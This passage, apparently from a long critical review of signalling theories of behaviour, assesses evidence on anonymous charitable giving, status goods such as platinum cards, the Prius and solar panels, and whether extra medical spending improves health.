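| What the donor chose | How charitable he seemed (0–100) |
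|---|---|
| Neither side learns who the other is | 86.5 |
| He sees a photo of the family | 79.3 |
| They exchange photos | 73.9 |
| The family sees a photo of him | 67.7 |

De Freitas and colleagues explain this by the way people choose friends and allies. The best partners help readily and expect little in return. A donor whom the family can't identify can't ask them for a favour later, so his gift is better evidence that he is generous by nature. The donor who only sent his own photo did worst, and a later experiment suggested this was because he seemed to feel superior to the family and to be less interested in getting to know them.

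In another experiment, participants compared a man who gave $10,000 anonymously, as $1,000 each to ten families, with a man who sent his photo and business card with each $1,000. When both gave the same total, only 4% thought the second man was more charitable. The share rose to 45% when the second man gave $50,000 and 47% when he gave $1 million. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that even a gift 100 times as large could not make up for revealing his identity.

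That conclusion is a little too strong. An even split suggests that participants as a group found the two men about equally charitable. The largest gifts also make little sense in the story, because the flood had affected only a few dozen families and $1 million would be enough for 1,000. The $50,000 gift is more plausible, and it is still striking that its donor did not win a majority despite helping five times as many families. A donor who handed over the money in person needed to give only about twice as much as the anonymous man to win a majority.

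Of people who imagined needing the money, 85% would have taken $20,000 from a donor who enclosed his photo rather than $10,000 from an anonymous donor. Only 48% of observers thought the donor of the larger gift was more charitable. If donors try to please observers, people in need could end up with less.

Publicity harms a donor's reputation less when it has an innocent explanation. Chapman and colleagues asked 313 Americans about Jordan, who gave money to a struggling restaurant either anonymously or under a real name. When the gift was public, participants thought Jordan was more eager to show off (3.62 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.55 when it was anonymous), but also more eager to encourage others to give (4.82 against 4.19). They rated an anonymous Jordan only slightly higher for qualities such as considerateness and trustworthiness (5.70 against 5.46).

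These experiments show that people admire anonymous donors they know about. They do not explain how a donor whose identity stays secret could benefit from that admiration.

### How a hidden gift could impress people

One answer is that people can often find out who an anonymous donor is. Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak (2018) developed a model, the signal-burying game, in which someone pays for a signal and then makes it hard to notice. Anyone who notices it also learns that the sender tried to hide it.

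Suppose half of the people a donor meets are selective and want only very generous friends, while the other half are casual and accept anyone fairly generous. Selective people have learned that very generous donors hide their gifts, so an open gift does not impress them. One hidden gift in three comes to light. A donor does better by hiding her gift if

*r*(*q*ₛ*a*ₛ + *q*𝑤*a*𝑤) > *q*𝑤*a*𝑤

Here *r* is the chance that an observer discovers the gift, *q*ₛ and *q*𝑤 are the shares of selective and casual people, and *a*ₛ and *a*𝑤 are what a friendship with each kind is worth to the donor. The table uses values from the paper's simulations and leaves out the cost of the gift, which is the same either way.

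| | Worth of a selective friend | Worth of a casual friend | Value of giving openly | Value of hiding the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very generous donor | 12 | 3 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | ⅓ × (6 + 1.5) = 2.5 |
| Fairly generous donor | 4 | 4 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | ⅓ × (2 + 2) = 1.33 |

Selective people are right to prefer donors who hide their gifts, because the very generous donor hides hers while the fairly generous one gives openly. The very generous donor loses some casual friends who never hear about her gift, but she doesn't value them much. The same pattern can arise if she values all friends equally but her hidden gifts are more likely to be discovered than the fairly generous donor's. When Hoffman and colleagues let donors choose how well to hide their gifts, the most generous were "modest, but not too modest" and hid them only as much as they needed to stand out.

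The model explains why an anonymous donor would pay the full price of a signal and then conceal it. Simpler theories of modesty explain only why someone would not buy the signal at all. For example, a famous businessman may wear a T-shirt instead of a suit because everyone already knows that he is rich.

Hoffman and colleagues go too far in saying that donations "are never fully anonymous", because the recipient, close friends or fellow donors often find out. Nobody can trace cash left in a collection box in an empty church, and if *r* is zero, a donor in the model has no reason to leave it there. The model also fits only half of Raihani's data. It can explain why donors hide large gifts but not why they hide small ones, because in the model the least generous people give nothing.

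### Giving to impress oneself

A simpler reason to give in secret is to think well of oneself. Grossman and Levy (2024), in *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me*, tried to separate this motive from concern for social image. They gave each of 960 Americans $2 and set aside another $2 for a charity the participant chose from a list. Participants could donate any part of their own $2, but the researchers reduced their contribution by the same amount, so the charity always received $2 and a donation only saved the researchers money. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule before deciding.

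Some participants decided while looking at a grey circle. Others saw a video of real eyes that looked at them and down at the keyboard, and a third group could turn the video off before deciding.

| | Gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Grey circle | 51.8% | $0.25 |
| Eyes | 57.3% | $0.33 |
| Eyes that participants could turn off | 57.0% | $0.34 |

About half of the people who saw only a circle gave money, although their gifts did nothing for the charity and nobody they knew would hear about them. This is strong evidence that people sometimes give for reasons other than results. Grossman and Levy attribute these gifts to self-image. Habit could also have played a part, as could a wish to look good to the researchers, who saw every decision but did not know anyone's name.

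The pictures of eyes did not significantly change how many people gave, but they raised the average gift by about eight cents. The evidence for that increase is not very strong. Grossman and Levy tested only for a rise, and neither group's increase on its own would have passed their correction for multiple comparisons in a test that also allowed for a fall. Earlier findings about pictures of eyes have also replicated poorly.

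Of the people who could turn the eyes off, 59% did so. They gave 33 cents on average, and those who left the eyes on gave 34 cents. If people had turned the eyes off to keep their money without feeling watched, we would expect them to have given less. Grossman and Levy think the effect of the eyes lasted after people had turned them off, but many participants may have turned them off because they found the video unpleasant.

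Wanting to impress oneself is a different hypothesis from wanting to impress others, though it can sound like signalling with the donor as her own audience. The two make different predictions depending on who knows about the gift and what they know. Suppose a woman supports a guide-dog school and privately learns that it wastes most of its money. She can carry on if she gives to impress her friends, because they have not heard about the waste. But if she gives to think well of herself, the news gives her a reason to switch charities, and the risk of such news gives her a reason to avoid it in the first place. An audience does not improve her self-image, and Savary and Goldsmith's experiments suggest that having one can even damage it by making her doubt her motives.

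A defender of the signalling account can argue that people care about self-image only because those who saw themselves as generous behaved generously and won friends. This may explain why people came to care about self-image, but it does not support the claim that donors today give to impress other people.

### Donors who choose by results

Donors who rely on GiveWell look like a clear exception to the claim that results matter little to donors. In the year to January 2026, GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million to programmes it expects to save about 86,000 lives, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). More than 35,000 donors contributed, and they left about 95% of the money for GiveWell to allocate. That is an odd choice for donors who want to display sympathy, because they can't tell their friends about a particular clinic or child.

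These donors are also unusual, so they don't refute a claim about what usually drives giving. Even if all of the $616 million had come from Americans, it would be about 0.1% of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. One large funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), provided $100 million of the $616 million.

In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) compared 119 effective altruists, who try to choose by results, with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public with similar backgrounds.

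| | Share of income given to charity | Empathy compared with the public | Reasoning compared with the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | 15.6% | Similar on most measures, but worse at recognising emotions in written statements | Higher on three of five measures |
| Organ donors | 10.5% | Higher on four of seven measures | Higher on one measure, lower on another |
| Public | 3.7% | – | – |

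The shares of income are self-reported. Participants also made 16 choices between a more and a less effective cause, and the researchers carried out one of each person's choices by donating $1. Both groups of altruists chose the more effective cause more often than the public did. Because the dollar was not theirs, these choices are evidence of what they prefer but not of what they would sacrifice for it.

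When asked, the organ donors placed less importance on effectiveness than the public did, but they chose effective causes more often. Hanson usually complains of the reverse, that people claim to care about results and then ignore them.

These studies also bear on whether donors who deliberate are as cold as observers think. Among both effective altruists and organ donors, more empathic people chose effective causes more often, even after Law and colleagues accounted for reasoning ability. Caring about results seems to go with empathy in these groups, although the correlation does not show that either causes the other.

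Observers may still have some reason to be wary of effective altruists as friends. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) asked the same three groups about their moral values. Effective altruists expressed less moral concern for friends and family than the other two groups, and placed less value on returning favours. The organ donors cared about friends and family as much as the public did, so people can help strangers without caring less about those close to them.

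If people give mainly to win friends who will help them later, as the signalling account suggests, it is strange that those who give the largest share of their income care least about reciprocity. However, effective altruists may say they care little about reciprocity because their movement admires impartiality. Neither paper varied who would see the participants' answers, so neither can show how much an audience matters to these donors.

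### Do effective altruists signal to each other?

At the 2015 effective altruism conference in San Francisco, Hanson challenged attendees to consider whether altruism is anything more than social signalling, and to notice the social biases in their own efforts to do good.

On this view, effective altruists differ from other donors mainly in their audience. A lawyer whose friends go to the opera gains more regard by supporting the opera than by buying bednets. If she joins a group whose members know what it costs to save a life, she may gain more from buying bednets.

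If this is true, the gifts are no less useful. A child whose bednet prevents malaria benefits just as much if the donor wanted praise. The finding would even be encouraging, because it would mean that the wish for praise can support effective giving when the audience knows and cares about results.

The explanation can also be tested, in principle. If an effective altruist privately learns that another charity does twice as much good as the one her friends admire, she should switch at once if she wants results, but wait until her friends know too if she wants their regard. Researchers could also follow people who leave effective altruism to see whether they keep giving to the same kinds of charity, although some might do so out of habit.

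### Could any evidence count against the account?

Together, these replies make the signalling account look impossible to refute. If it fits every possible gift, it cannot predict which gifts people will make. It can explain public gifts as a way to win praise openly, hidden gifts as a way to win praise from the few who find out, ineffective gifts as a way to impress ordinary friends, and effective gifts as a way to impress effective altruists. Chan and Feldman's participants preferred a charity that kept donors anonymous, but even that could be a way of displaying pure motives.

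If a defender of the signalling account says that signallers often hide their gifts too, anonymous gifts count less against the account, but signed gifts also count less in its favour. Suppose the account implies a 90% chance that a donor will sign her gift, and a rival account implies 60%. A signed gift then favours signalling by 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1, while an anonymous gift favours the rival by 40 to 10, or 4 to 1. If the defender's claim lowers the 90% to 60%, neither kind of gift favours either account.

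The best reply is that researchers should test particular models of signalling, which do rule some things out. The burying model, for example, requires that hidden gifts have some chance of being discovered, and that the most generous donors either care especially about selective people or are more likely than others to be discovered.

Quillien (2019), in *Universal modesty in signal-burying games*, complicates this reply by showing that the same game can lead all donors to hide their gifts. In Quillien's simpler version, all friendships are worth the same. Suppose 30% of observers are casual, and the most generous donors' hidden gifts come to light 80% of the time. If other donors' hidden gifts come to light only 20% of the time, those donors can do better by giving openly. If that figure is 50%, they can do better by hiding their gifts too, provided that most of the hidden gifts people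 discover come from the most generous donors.

The game can therefore explain both a town where only some donors hide their gifts and one where all do. Researchers can still get a prediction from it if they measure how often hidden gifts come to light before they look at who hides them. Hoffman et al. and Quillien supported their models with mathematics and computer simulations, not with data on real donors.

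A fundraising website could run a more direct test. It could let every donor hide her name from the public page, then tell a random half that the fundraiser will still see the name and the other half that nobody will.

| Why a donor hides her name | When she should hide it most often |
|---|---|
| To impress the few who find out | When the fundraiser will see it |
| To be sure of her own motives, or to avoid further appeals | When nobody will see it |
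| To avoid outdoing other donors on the page | About equally often in both cases |

If donors hid their names more often when nobody would see them, that would be evidence against the burying model's explanation of gifts on such websites.

It would provide much less evidence about the ultimate version of the signalling account, because evolved sympathy could lead someone to give even when no one will ever know. Defenders can hold both versions, but they need to say in advance which one a study tests. Otherwise they can attribute gifts that respond to an audience to deliberate signalling and all other gifts to evolved sympathy, and no pattern of giving could count against them.

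## Status goods and visibly green products

Signalling is easier to test in purchases than in gifts, because a researcher can offer two products that do the same job and differ only in what they show other people. If buyers pay more for the more impressive product, the extra amount measures how much they value the display.

### From wealth to taste, loyalty and concern

The economist Thorstein Veblen coined the term "conspicuous consumption" at the end of the 19th century (Knowledge at Wharton, *Conspicuous Consumption and Race*). He thought the rich had to display their wealth to win respect, because "esteem is awarded only on evidence" (quoted in Sexton and Sexton, 2011, *Conspicuous Conservation*).

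In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Simler and Hanson argue that products also display taste, loyalty and concern for others. A football shirt can show loyalty to a club, for example, and a hybrid car can show concern for the environment. The marketing researcher Bellezza argues that traditional luxury goods have lost some of their signalling value as they have become more common, and that alternative ways to display wealth have emerged, such as vintage and inconspicuous products. *People who show off luxury vacations are viewed as warmer* (Dolan, 2025) describes research which found that people who flaunt expensive holidays or possessions seem rich, but that those who flaunt holidays seem warmer than those who flaunt possessions.

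Almost any purchase shows something about the buyer, but that may not be why he bought it. A man may wear his club's shirt because he loves the club, and he might wear it even when he is home alone. The most useful studies therefore keep what a product does the same and change only what other people can see or what they will think of it.

### What a platinum card is worth

In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) worked with a large Indonesian bank to test whether people want a product for its status. To get the bank's platinum credit card, new customers needed an income of about $35,500 a year, far more than most Indonesians earn. The card also came with a higher credit limit, airport lounge access and discounts, so its popularity alone would not show that people wanted it for status.

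To separate the two, the bank phoned gold-card customers and offered them all the platinum benefits for an extra $26 a year. It offered some of them a platinum card and others a new gold card with the same benefits. Of those offered the platinum card, 21.0% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered the gold one. A third group, whom callers described as top customers, also got the platinum offer, and 23.0% accepted. The bank reached 835 people in all. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that the average customer valued the status of the card at about $15.50 a year. This estimate is rough because it relies on a discount that the bank offered only to people who had already refused.

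Only 1% of the customers who refused the gold card and answered a follow-up survey said they doubted that it would really bring platinum benefits. A bigger weakness is that callers promoted the platinum card more warmly. They called it "elegantly designed" and said everybody would notice the difference, but told the other group that the new card would look just like the old one. Some customers may have responded to the sales pitch, or simply liked the dark purple design.

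A second experiment avoided this problem. The bank offered 93 platinum customers a "diamond" card with identical benefits and a slightly higher fee. Everyone heard the same description of the new card, but callers also told some customers that people with lower incomes could now get the platinum card. Of the customers who heard this news, 40.5% (17 of 42) accepted the offer, compared with 21.6% (11 of 51) of the others. With so few customers, the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). If it is real, a liking for the design cannot explain it, because the news changed only what the platinum card signalled about its owner's income.

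In bank records for 2,492 customers, restaurants, bars and other social places accounted for 11.4% of card transactions by the gold customers with the highest credit limits and about 17.5% by the platinum customers with the lowest. A survey found no clear difference in how often the two groups ate out, and 48% of platinum customers had another card that offered cash back, which the platinum card did not offer in restaurants. Customers who chose the platinum card may have cared more about status to begin with, but we would expect people who wanted to be seen with the card to use it in front of friends and give up cash back to do so.

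Self-image also affects demand for luxury goods. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 405 online participants to write about either something that had made them proud or the last film they had seen, and then to choose between gift certificates for luxury and ordinary clothing. Those who wrote about their achievements were willing to pay a smaller premium for the luxury brand. People may want others' admiration less when they already think well of themselves.

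### Visible spending and group income

The card experiments involved fairly rich bank customers and one product. In *Conspicuous Consumption and Race*, Charles, Hurst and Roussanov (2008) looked for status-seeking in the budgets of ordinary American households. They used the Consumer Expenditure Survey for 1986–2002 and counted clothing, jewellery and cars as visible goods. According to Slate, Black and Hispanic households spent up to 30% more on these goods than white households with comparable incomes.

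Charles and colleagues attribute the gap to what strangers assume about a person's income. Suppose two men each earn $60,000, but the average income is $40,000 in the first man's group and $80,000 in the second's. A stranger who knows only the averages will underestimate the first man's income and overestimate the second's, so the first man has more to gain from wearing an expensive watch.

If this is correct, people of any race should spend less on visible goods when others of their race in the same state are richer. Charles and colleagues found this pattern within each racial group, and differences in group income explained most of the racial gap in visible spending. A fixed cultural taste for display would not explain why white households also spent more on visible goods where other white people were poorer. They also consider whether such spending helps explain why minority households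 save less and spend less on education and health.

These are correlations, though, and Bursztyn and colleagues point out that unobserved differences in taste could also produce them. Differences in need could too. For example, a state with poorer residents may have worse public transport, so households there may buy cars to get to work rather than to signal status.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Conspicuous consumption and “race”* (2013) found that Black and Coloured households in South Africa also spent relatively more on visible goods than comparable white households. But in *The local Joneses*, Charles and Lundy (2013) compared 18 large American metropolitan areas and found that households in more unequal places spent more overall, mostly on housing and food rather than on more visible goods. A larger house can also signal status, though food eaten at home seldom does.

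### The recognisable look of the Prius

Most early hybrid cars looked like the petrol version of the same model except for a badge, but the Toyota Prius had its own shape. In a survey reported by the New York Times in 2007, 57% of Prius buyers said their main reason for choosing it was that "it makes a statement about me".

Sexton and Sexton estimated how much buyers value being seen as green when they drive a Prius. They used records of 3.9 million vehicles in 511 Colorado zip codes and 4.2 million in 412 Washington zip codes, and took support for the Democratic Party as a measure of how much local people cared about the environment. All hybrids should be more popular in greener places. But if owners also want their neighbours to know that they are green, the Prius should gain more than other hybrids, because neighbours can recognise it.

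The Prius was more common in Democratic areas than its environmental rating would predict, even after allowing for income and population density. The Honda Civic Hybrid and Toyota Camry Hybrid were less common there than their ratings would predict, which suggests that some buyers chose a Prius instead. Sexton and Sexton attribute about 33% of the Prius's market share in Colorado and 10% in Washington to its value as a signal.

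To convert these shares into dollars, Sexton and Sexton calculated the price rise that would have reduced Prius sales by the same amount. If sales fall by 1.6% for each 1% increase in price, a 33% loss corresponds to a price rise of about 21%, or $4,200. If sales fall by 4.8% instead, the figure is $1,400. For Washington the range is $430 to $1,290. Sexton and Sexton had no estimate of how Prius buyers respond to price, so they took the 1.6% and 4.8% figures from older studies of the Toyota Corolla and Honda Accord.

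Delgado, Harriger and Khanna (2015) estimated the Prius's value as a signal at $587, or 4.5% of the car's value, which is near the bottom of this range. They compared the Prius with hybrids that look identical to their petrol versions.

Both studies suggest that people pay for the look of the Prius, but they may not be paying only for social image. A buyer who wants to see herself as green might enjoy owning an unmistakably green car even if her neighbours never noticed it. Such buyers are probably more common in Democratic areas, so they could account for part of the pattern Sexton and Sexton found.

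### Teslas, solar panels and the neighbours' politics

Electric cars have since taken over much of the Prius's role. Davis, Li and Springel's *Political Ideology and U.S. Electric Vehicle Adoption* (2026) found that about half of new electric vehicles in 2012–2023 went to the 10% most Democratic counties, which accounted for only 30% of all new vehicles. In their survey, 95% of answers about whether Tesla's Model Y is electric were correct, compared with 53% for Volkswagen's ID.4.

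Teslas then acquired a different political meaning. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022 and later campaigned for Donald Trump and worked in his administration. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) compared changes in Tesla's sales between more and less Democratic counties, and with changes in sales of other electric and hybrid cars. They estimate that without Musk's politics, Tesla would have sold 1 to 1.26 million more cars in the United States by April 2025, an increase of 67–83%.

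Industry analysts interviewed by Axios for *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) doubted that the effect was so large, since Tesla's American sales peaked at about 671,000 in 2023. The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Sales had been growing faster in Democratic counties than elsewhere, but the pattern reversed soon after Musk bought Twitter. Pallottini and Shchukina, cited by Davis and colleagues, estimate that buyers in Democratic zip codes in Texas were willing to pay $12,000 less for a Tesla in 2025 than in 2021.

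Buyers who turned away from Tesla switched to other electric and hybrid cars almost one for one, so most still seem to have wanted a green car. Some may have been embarrassed to be seen in a Tesla, while others may not have wanted to give Musk their money. The sales figures are consistent with both motives. Bumper stickers are better evidence of embarrassment, because a sticker reading "I bought this car before I knew Elon was crazy" can change what other drivers think of the owner but doesn't get him any money back from Musk.

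Solar panels make it easier to separate social image from self-image, because some roofs face the street and others do not. Bollinger, Gillingham and Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Self- and Social Signaling*, studied 40% of the detached single-family households in California. An increase of one standard deviation in the Republican share of a neighbourhood raised the amount Democrats would pay for solar panels by $377, or 1.2% of the average installation cost. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that a Democrat surrounded by Republicans becomes less sure that she is the green person she wants to be, and that installing panels reassures her.

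Visibility had the opposite effect. Panels that neighbours could see were less attractive in more Republican areas, and Democratic households would pay $124 on average to avoid standing out. This supports the idea that people respond to what their particular audience approves of, but it shows that being seen can discourage a useful purchase. A homeowner can still tell her neighbours about panels they can't see, so part of the $377 may reflect social image.

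*Visibility and Peer Influence in Durable Good Adoption* found that visible solar panels encouraged other households on the same street to install their own, even 500 metres away, while hidden panels had an effect only within 100 metres. Those households might have wanted to keep up with their neighbours, but seeing the panels could also have persuaded them that solar power was practical.

### Experiments that try to awaken a wish for status

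Psychologists have also used priming to try to change how much people want status. They ask participants to read or look at something that brings a motive to mind, then see whether it affects a later choice. Griskevicius, Tybur and Van den Bergh (2010), in *Going Green to Be Seen*, gave students a story about starting a job at a prestigious company and hoping for promotion. Other students read about a lost concert ticket, and some in the first experiment read nothing. All of them then imagined choosing between green products and more luxurious ones.

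| Experiment | Students | Effect of the status story |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions cost the same | 168 | More chose the green car (55% instead of 37%), cleaner (42% instead of 26%) and dishwasher (49% instead of 35%) |
| Shopping in a store or alone online | 93 | Green products became more attractive in the store (*d* = 0.48) and perhaps less attractive online (*d* = 0.41) |
| Green version about 20% dearer or cheaper | 156 | Green products became more attractive when dearer (*d* = 0.33) and perhaps less attractive when cheaper (*d* = 0.25) |

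This is what one would expect if green products are costly signals, since a private purchase can't impress anyone and a cheap one may suggest that the buyer can't afford better. *Signaling Can Increase Consumers' Willingness to Pay for Green Products* (Berger, 2019) similarly recommends that companies make green products recognisable and more expensive than ordinary ones.

But the evidence is fairly weak. Nobody bought anything, and the second experiment had only about 23 students in each of its four groups. The two "perhaps" results were not statistically significant, and most of the others only narrowly passed the usual 5% threshold.

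Three years earlier, in *Blatant benevolence and conspicuous consumption*, Griskevicius and other colleagues had primed romantic motives instead. Men who had been thinking about romance said they would spend more on conspicuous luxuries. Other psychologists reported similar effects of "mating primes" on spending and risk-taking.

Replication Index's *Replicability Report No.2* (2016) describes how David Shanks and colleagues tested these claims in 2015. They first plotted the published results by effect size and precision. If researchers publish everything, small studies should scatter evenly around the result of the large ones. The plot was clearly lopsided, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results were missing. Researchers may have left such results unpublished, or tried different analyses until one gave a significant effect. Shanks and colleagues then ran eight experiments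 of their own with more than 1,600 participants and found no significant effects.

Some of the original researchers objected that Shanks's team had used a weak prime. His team disagreed and called for large new experiments with plans registered in advance.

Simler and Hanson cite both of Griskevicius's papers. The failed replications directly weaken the earlier paper and the book's use of mating primes to argue that people show off to attract partners. They matter less for the book's claim that romance makes people more generous, because Shanks and colleagues tested spending and risk-taking, not charity. The men's competition on the marathon pages is also separate evidence for the generosity claim, since it involved real gifts and no priming.

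Shanks and colleagues did not test the status story used in *Going Green to Be Seen*. But that paper relies on the same kind of priming and on small samples, so it needs a large replication before anyone places much confidence in its results. The studies of credit cards, Priuses and solar panels do not depend on priming.

### When is buying status a mistake?

It is harder to call a purchase suboptimal than a donation. A donor who says she wants to prevent blindness has named a goal by which others can judge her gift. If a man pays $15.50 a year for a card that impresses his friends, and values their admiration at $20, he has spent his money well by his own standard. His friends may also learn something useful, such as who can afford to invest in their business.

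High rank is scarce. Suppose two neighbours, Maria and Tom, are each replacing a car. A luxury model costs $10,000 more than a plain one, and its extra comfort is worth $4,000 to its owner. Having the better car of the two is worth another $8,000 in standing, and having the worse one feels like a loss of $8,000. If the cars are equally good, neither neighbour gains or loses standing. The table shows how much better or worse off Maria is under each combination of choices than if both bought plain cars.

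| | Tom buys plain | Tom buys luxury |
|---|---|---|
| Maria buys plain | $0 | −$8,000 |
| Maria buys luxury | +$2,000 | −$6,000 |

Maria is $2,000 better off buying the luxury car, whichever car Tom buys. The same is true for Tom, so both buy luxury cars and each ends up $6,000 worse off than if both had bought plain ones. Neither has made a mistake, because switching to a plain car alone would leave either of them worse off. A $3,000 tax on luxury cars would help them both, because each would then prefer a plain car and neither would pay the tax.

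The diamond card experiment suggests that such losses occur in practice. When customers with lower incomes gained access to the platinum card, its existing holders apparently valued it less, although its benefits had not changed. But the size of the loss depends on how much people enjoy what they buy. If the extra comfort were worth $11,000 to each neighbour, both would gain $1,000 by buying luxury cars. Caplan had this kind of case in mind when he defended signalling that people enjoy.

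Competition can be useful if the neighbours compete to look green. Suppose the more expensive car is a hybrid, and each hybrid prevents $7,000 of pollution harm to other people. Maria and Tom together lose $12,000, but other people gain $14,000.

Even so, the money may not go where it would do the most good. If Maria could prevent $20,000 of harm by spending the same $10,000 on insulating her house, she might still buy the hybrid, because Tom can't see the insulation. A donor faces the same problem when she chooses between a charity that impresses her friends and one that does more good. In *Conspicuous conservation*, the published version of their Prius study, Sexton and Sexton therefore suggest that governments should direct their support to less visible ways of protecting the environment, which people will otherwise neglect.

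## Medical spending as a way to show care

Americans spend far more on medicine than on status goods. Hanson (2022) cites a figure of 19.7% of national income for medical spending in 2020, and he thinks much of this spending does little for health. He argues that people pay for the medical care of relatives, friends and fellow citizens partly to show that they care about them. A family may therefore keep paying for treatment after it has stopped helping the patient.

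### Caring for sick allies

In *Why Health Is Not Special*, Hanson (2002) traces this habit to our ancestors' dependence on allies. Among the Ache, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, people get sick or injured about once a month. Relatives and friends bring them food, and those who give more tend to receive more when they are ill. Helping someone through a long illness is good evidence of loyalty because it demands a lot from the helper. Someone who plans to betray a friend can keep doing small daily favours until the day before, so those favours reveal little about loyalty.

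Hanson compares medicine to a box of chocolates given as a gift. People choose a box large enough to distinguish them from someone who cares less, rather than estimating how hungry the recipient is. The quality of the chocolates affects how generous the giver looks only if both people know about it. Givers do care about the recipient, but they may care even more about convincing others that they do.

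Suppose a second scan costs a man $1,000 and gives his wife a health benefit he values at $200. He will still pay if he values her confidence in his devotion at more than $800. Refusing could be awkward even if the scan were useless. In *Discover Your Inner Economist*, Cowen asks what kind of man would tell his wife that he had weighed costs and benefits before paying for another biopsy for her cancer.

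*Showing that you care* (2008), Hanson's fuller statement of the theory, applies it to a long list of puzzles about medicine. Most of these puzzles have other possible explanations.

| Prediction | Evidence that Hanson cites | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra care does little for health | Regions and people that use more medicine are not clearly healthier | Insurance makes care of little value cheap to the patient |
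| People who most need reassurance get more care | Women, parents and married people see doctors more often, though they tend to be healthier | Husbands and wives notice symptoms and urge each other to go |
| Spending depends on what others spend | Richer countries spend a larger share of income on medicine, but richer people within a country spend a smaller share | Insurers pay most bills, so a patient's own income matters less |
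| People help more with illness than with other troubles | Many charities help the sick, but few help people through divorce or a failed career | Money may do more for illness than for heartbreak |
| Patients ignore facts about quality that their allies don't know | Few heart patients use published death rates | Patients haven't seen the figures or find them hard to use |

The last prediction is the most distinctive. Pennsylvania once published death rates for heart surgeons and hospitals, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Patients could choose among hospitals with rates from 1% to 5%, but only 4 of 474 patients said the figures had influenced their choice, and only 8% were willing to pay $50 to see them. In another study, a hospital with twice the death rate of its competitor had 0.8% fewer patients, while a press report of one suspicious death reduced a hospital's patients by 9%.

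Hanson's theory can explain why people react more to an alarming newspaper story about a hospital than to its official death rates. A husband who takes his wife to that hospital looks careless to friends who have read the story, but few of them know the death rates. However, people may also react more to the story because it is easier to remember than a table of statistics.

The heart patients are a problem for the signalling account of charity. That account predicts that people pay more attention to results when they are the ones who benefit, yet these patients were choosing who would operate on their own hearts. If people neglect information about results even when their lives depend on it, a donor who never looks up a charity's results may still care about them.

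Academic referees repeatedly rejected Hanson's paper. One pointed out, in comments Hanson published in *Showing That You Care* on Overcoming Bias, that national health insurance mostly pays for people who are not the taxpayer's allies. Hanson theorizes that governments use health care to make a country feel like a tribe, and he notes that Germany introduced national insurance in 1883 partly to win the allegiance of discontented workers. His theory better explains why a government might offer insurance than why taxpayers would want to buy it for strangers.

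### Three trials of cheaper care

Hanson first argues that extra medicine does little good. His essay *Cut Medicine in Half* (Cato Unbound, 2007) cites research on five million elderly Americans. In regions that spent $1,000 more on patients in their last six months, patients lived somewhere between five days longer and 20 days less. But regions differ in many other ways, so Hanson relies more on experiments that randomly gave some people cheaper care.

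| Trial | Who took part | Effect on care | Effect on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Health Insurance Experiment, 1974–1982 | Over 2,000 families in six American cities, for three to five years | Free care raised spending by about 30% | Better eyesight and lower blood pressure, but no clear change in general health |
| Oregon lottery for Medicaid, from 2008 | Poor adults, about 8,700 of whom gained free public insurance, for two years | 93% got all the care they needed, compared with 69% without it | Better self-rated health and less depression, but no clear change in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar |
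| Hospital insurance in Karnataka, India | 52,300 people, half of whom got free or cheap access, for 3.5 years | 13.5% a year used the insurance at 18 months, compared with 7.7% | 3 of about 650 estimates were significant after correction for multiple tests |

RAND, an American research institute, compared free care with plans that made families pay part of their bills. Families on the least generous plan paid 95% of their bills, up to $1,000 a year. Medical spending was about 50% higher for families with free care, according to Newhouse (1984), in *Cost Sharing for Medical Care Services*, although Hanson uses the lower figure in the table. The trial enrolled nobody over 61, and poorer families had lower limits on what they paid, according to RAND's history of the experiment. These limits protected everyone against very large bills, so the trial can't show what happens to people with no insurance.

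The RAND data suggested that free care added about seven weeks to a person's life. Hanson estimated that the extra care corresponded to a quarter of American medical spending, or about 3.5% of national income at the time. For someone with an income of $40,000, that is $1,400 a year, or $105,000 over 75 years. This comes to about $780,000 per year of life gained, which would be very poor value. But the seven-week estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so its margin of error runs from zero or below to at least 14 weeks.

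Dropouts could also have distorted the experiment's results. Paduda (2007) reports that fewer than 0.5% of people with free care dropped out, compared with 6.7% of those who had to pay. If people tended to leave the paying plans when they fell ill, the paying group would have looked healthier than it really was, hiding some of the benefit of free care.

Hanson dismisses the improvement in blood pressure because RAND tracked about 30 measures, and about one of them should pass a 3% significance test by luck even if free care had no effect. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who criticised Hanson's evidence in 2024 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives good reasons to think the result was real. The improvement was three times as large among people with high blood pressure, and free care made them 20 percentage points more likely to get treatment for it. Luck alone would not explain why the benefit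 appeared among the people doctors were treating.

The Oregon trial was too small to settle whether the extra treatment worked. In Alexander's example, 17.5% of the insured group took diabetes drugs, compared with 12.5% of the others. These drugs usually lower HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, by about one percentage point, so if an extra 5% of people take them, the group's average should fall by about 0.05 points. The trial's margin of error ran from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 0.1, so it could not show whether the drugs had their usual effect or none.

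The self-reported improvements are harder to interpret. With insurance, 68% of patients described their health as at least good, compared with 55% without it, but about two thirds of this gain appeared before they had much chance to see a doctor. They may have been relieved to have insurance, which is a real benefit but doesn't show that medicine made them healthier.

Hanson emphasises that use of the insurance in Karnataka rose by 74% at 18 months and by 400% at 3.5 years. Those percentages are large because so few people used it to begin with. At 18 months, about six more people in every hundred were using it each year, or perhaps nine over the whole period. Even if treatment improved the health of all nine by a full standard deviation, which would be a huge effect, average health would rise by only 0.09 standard deviations, and the researchers could not rule out effects of 0.11. Also,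 more than half of those who tried to use their insurance card said the doctor refused it.

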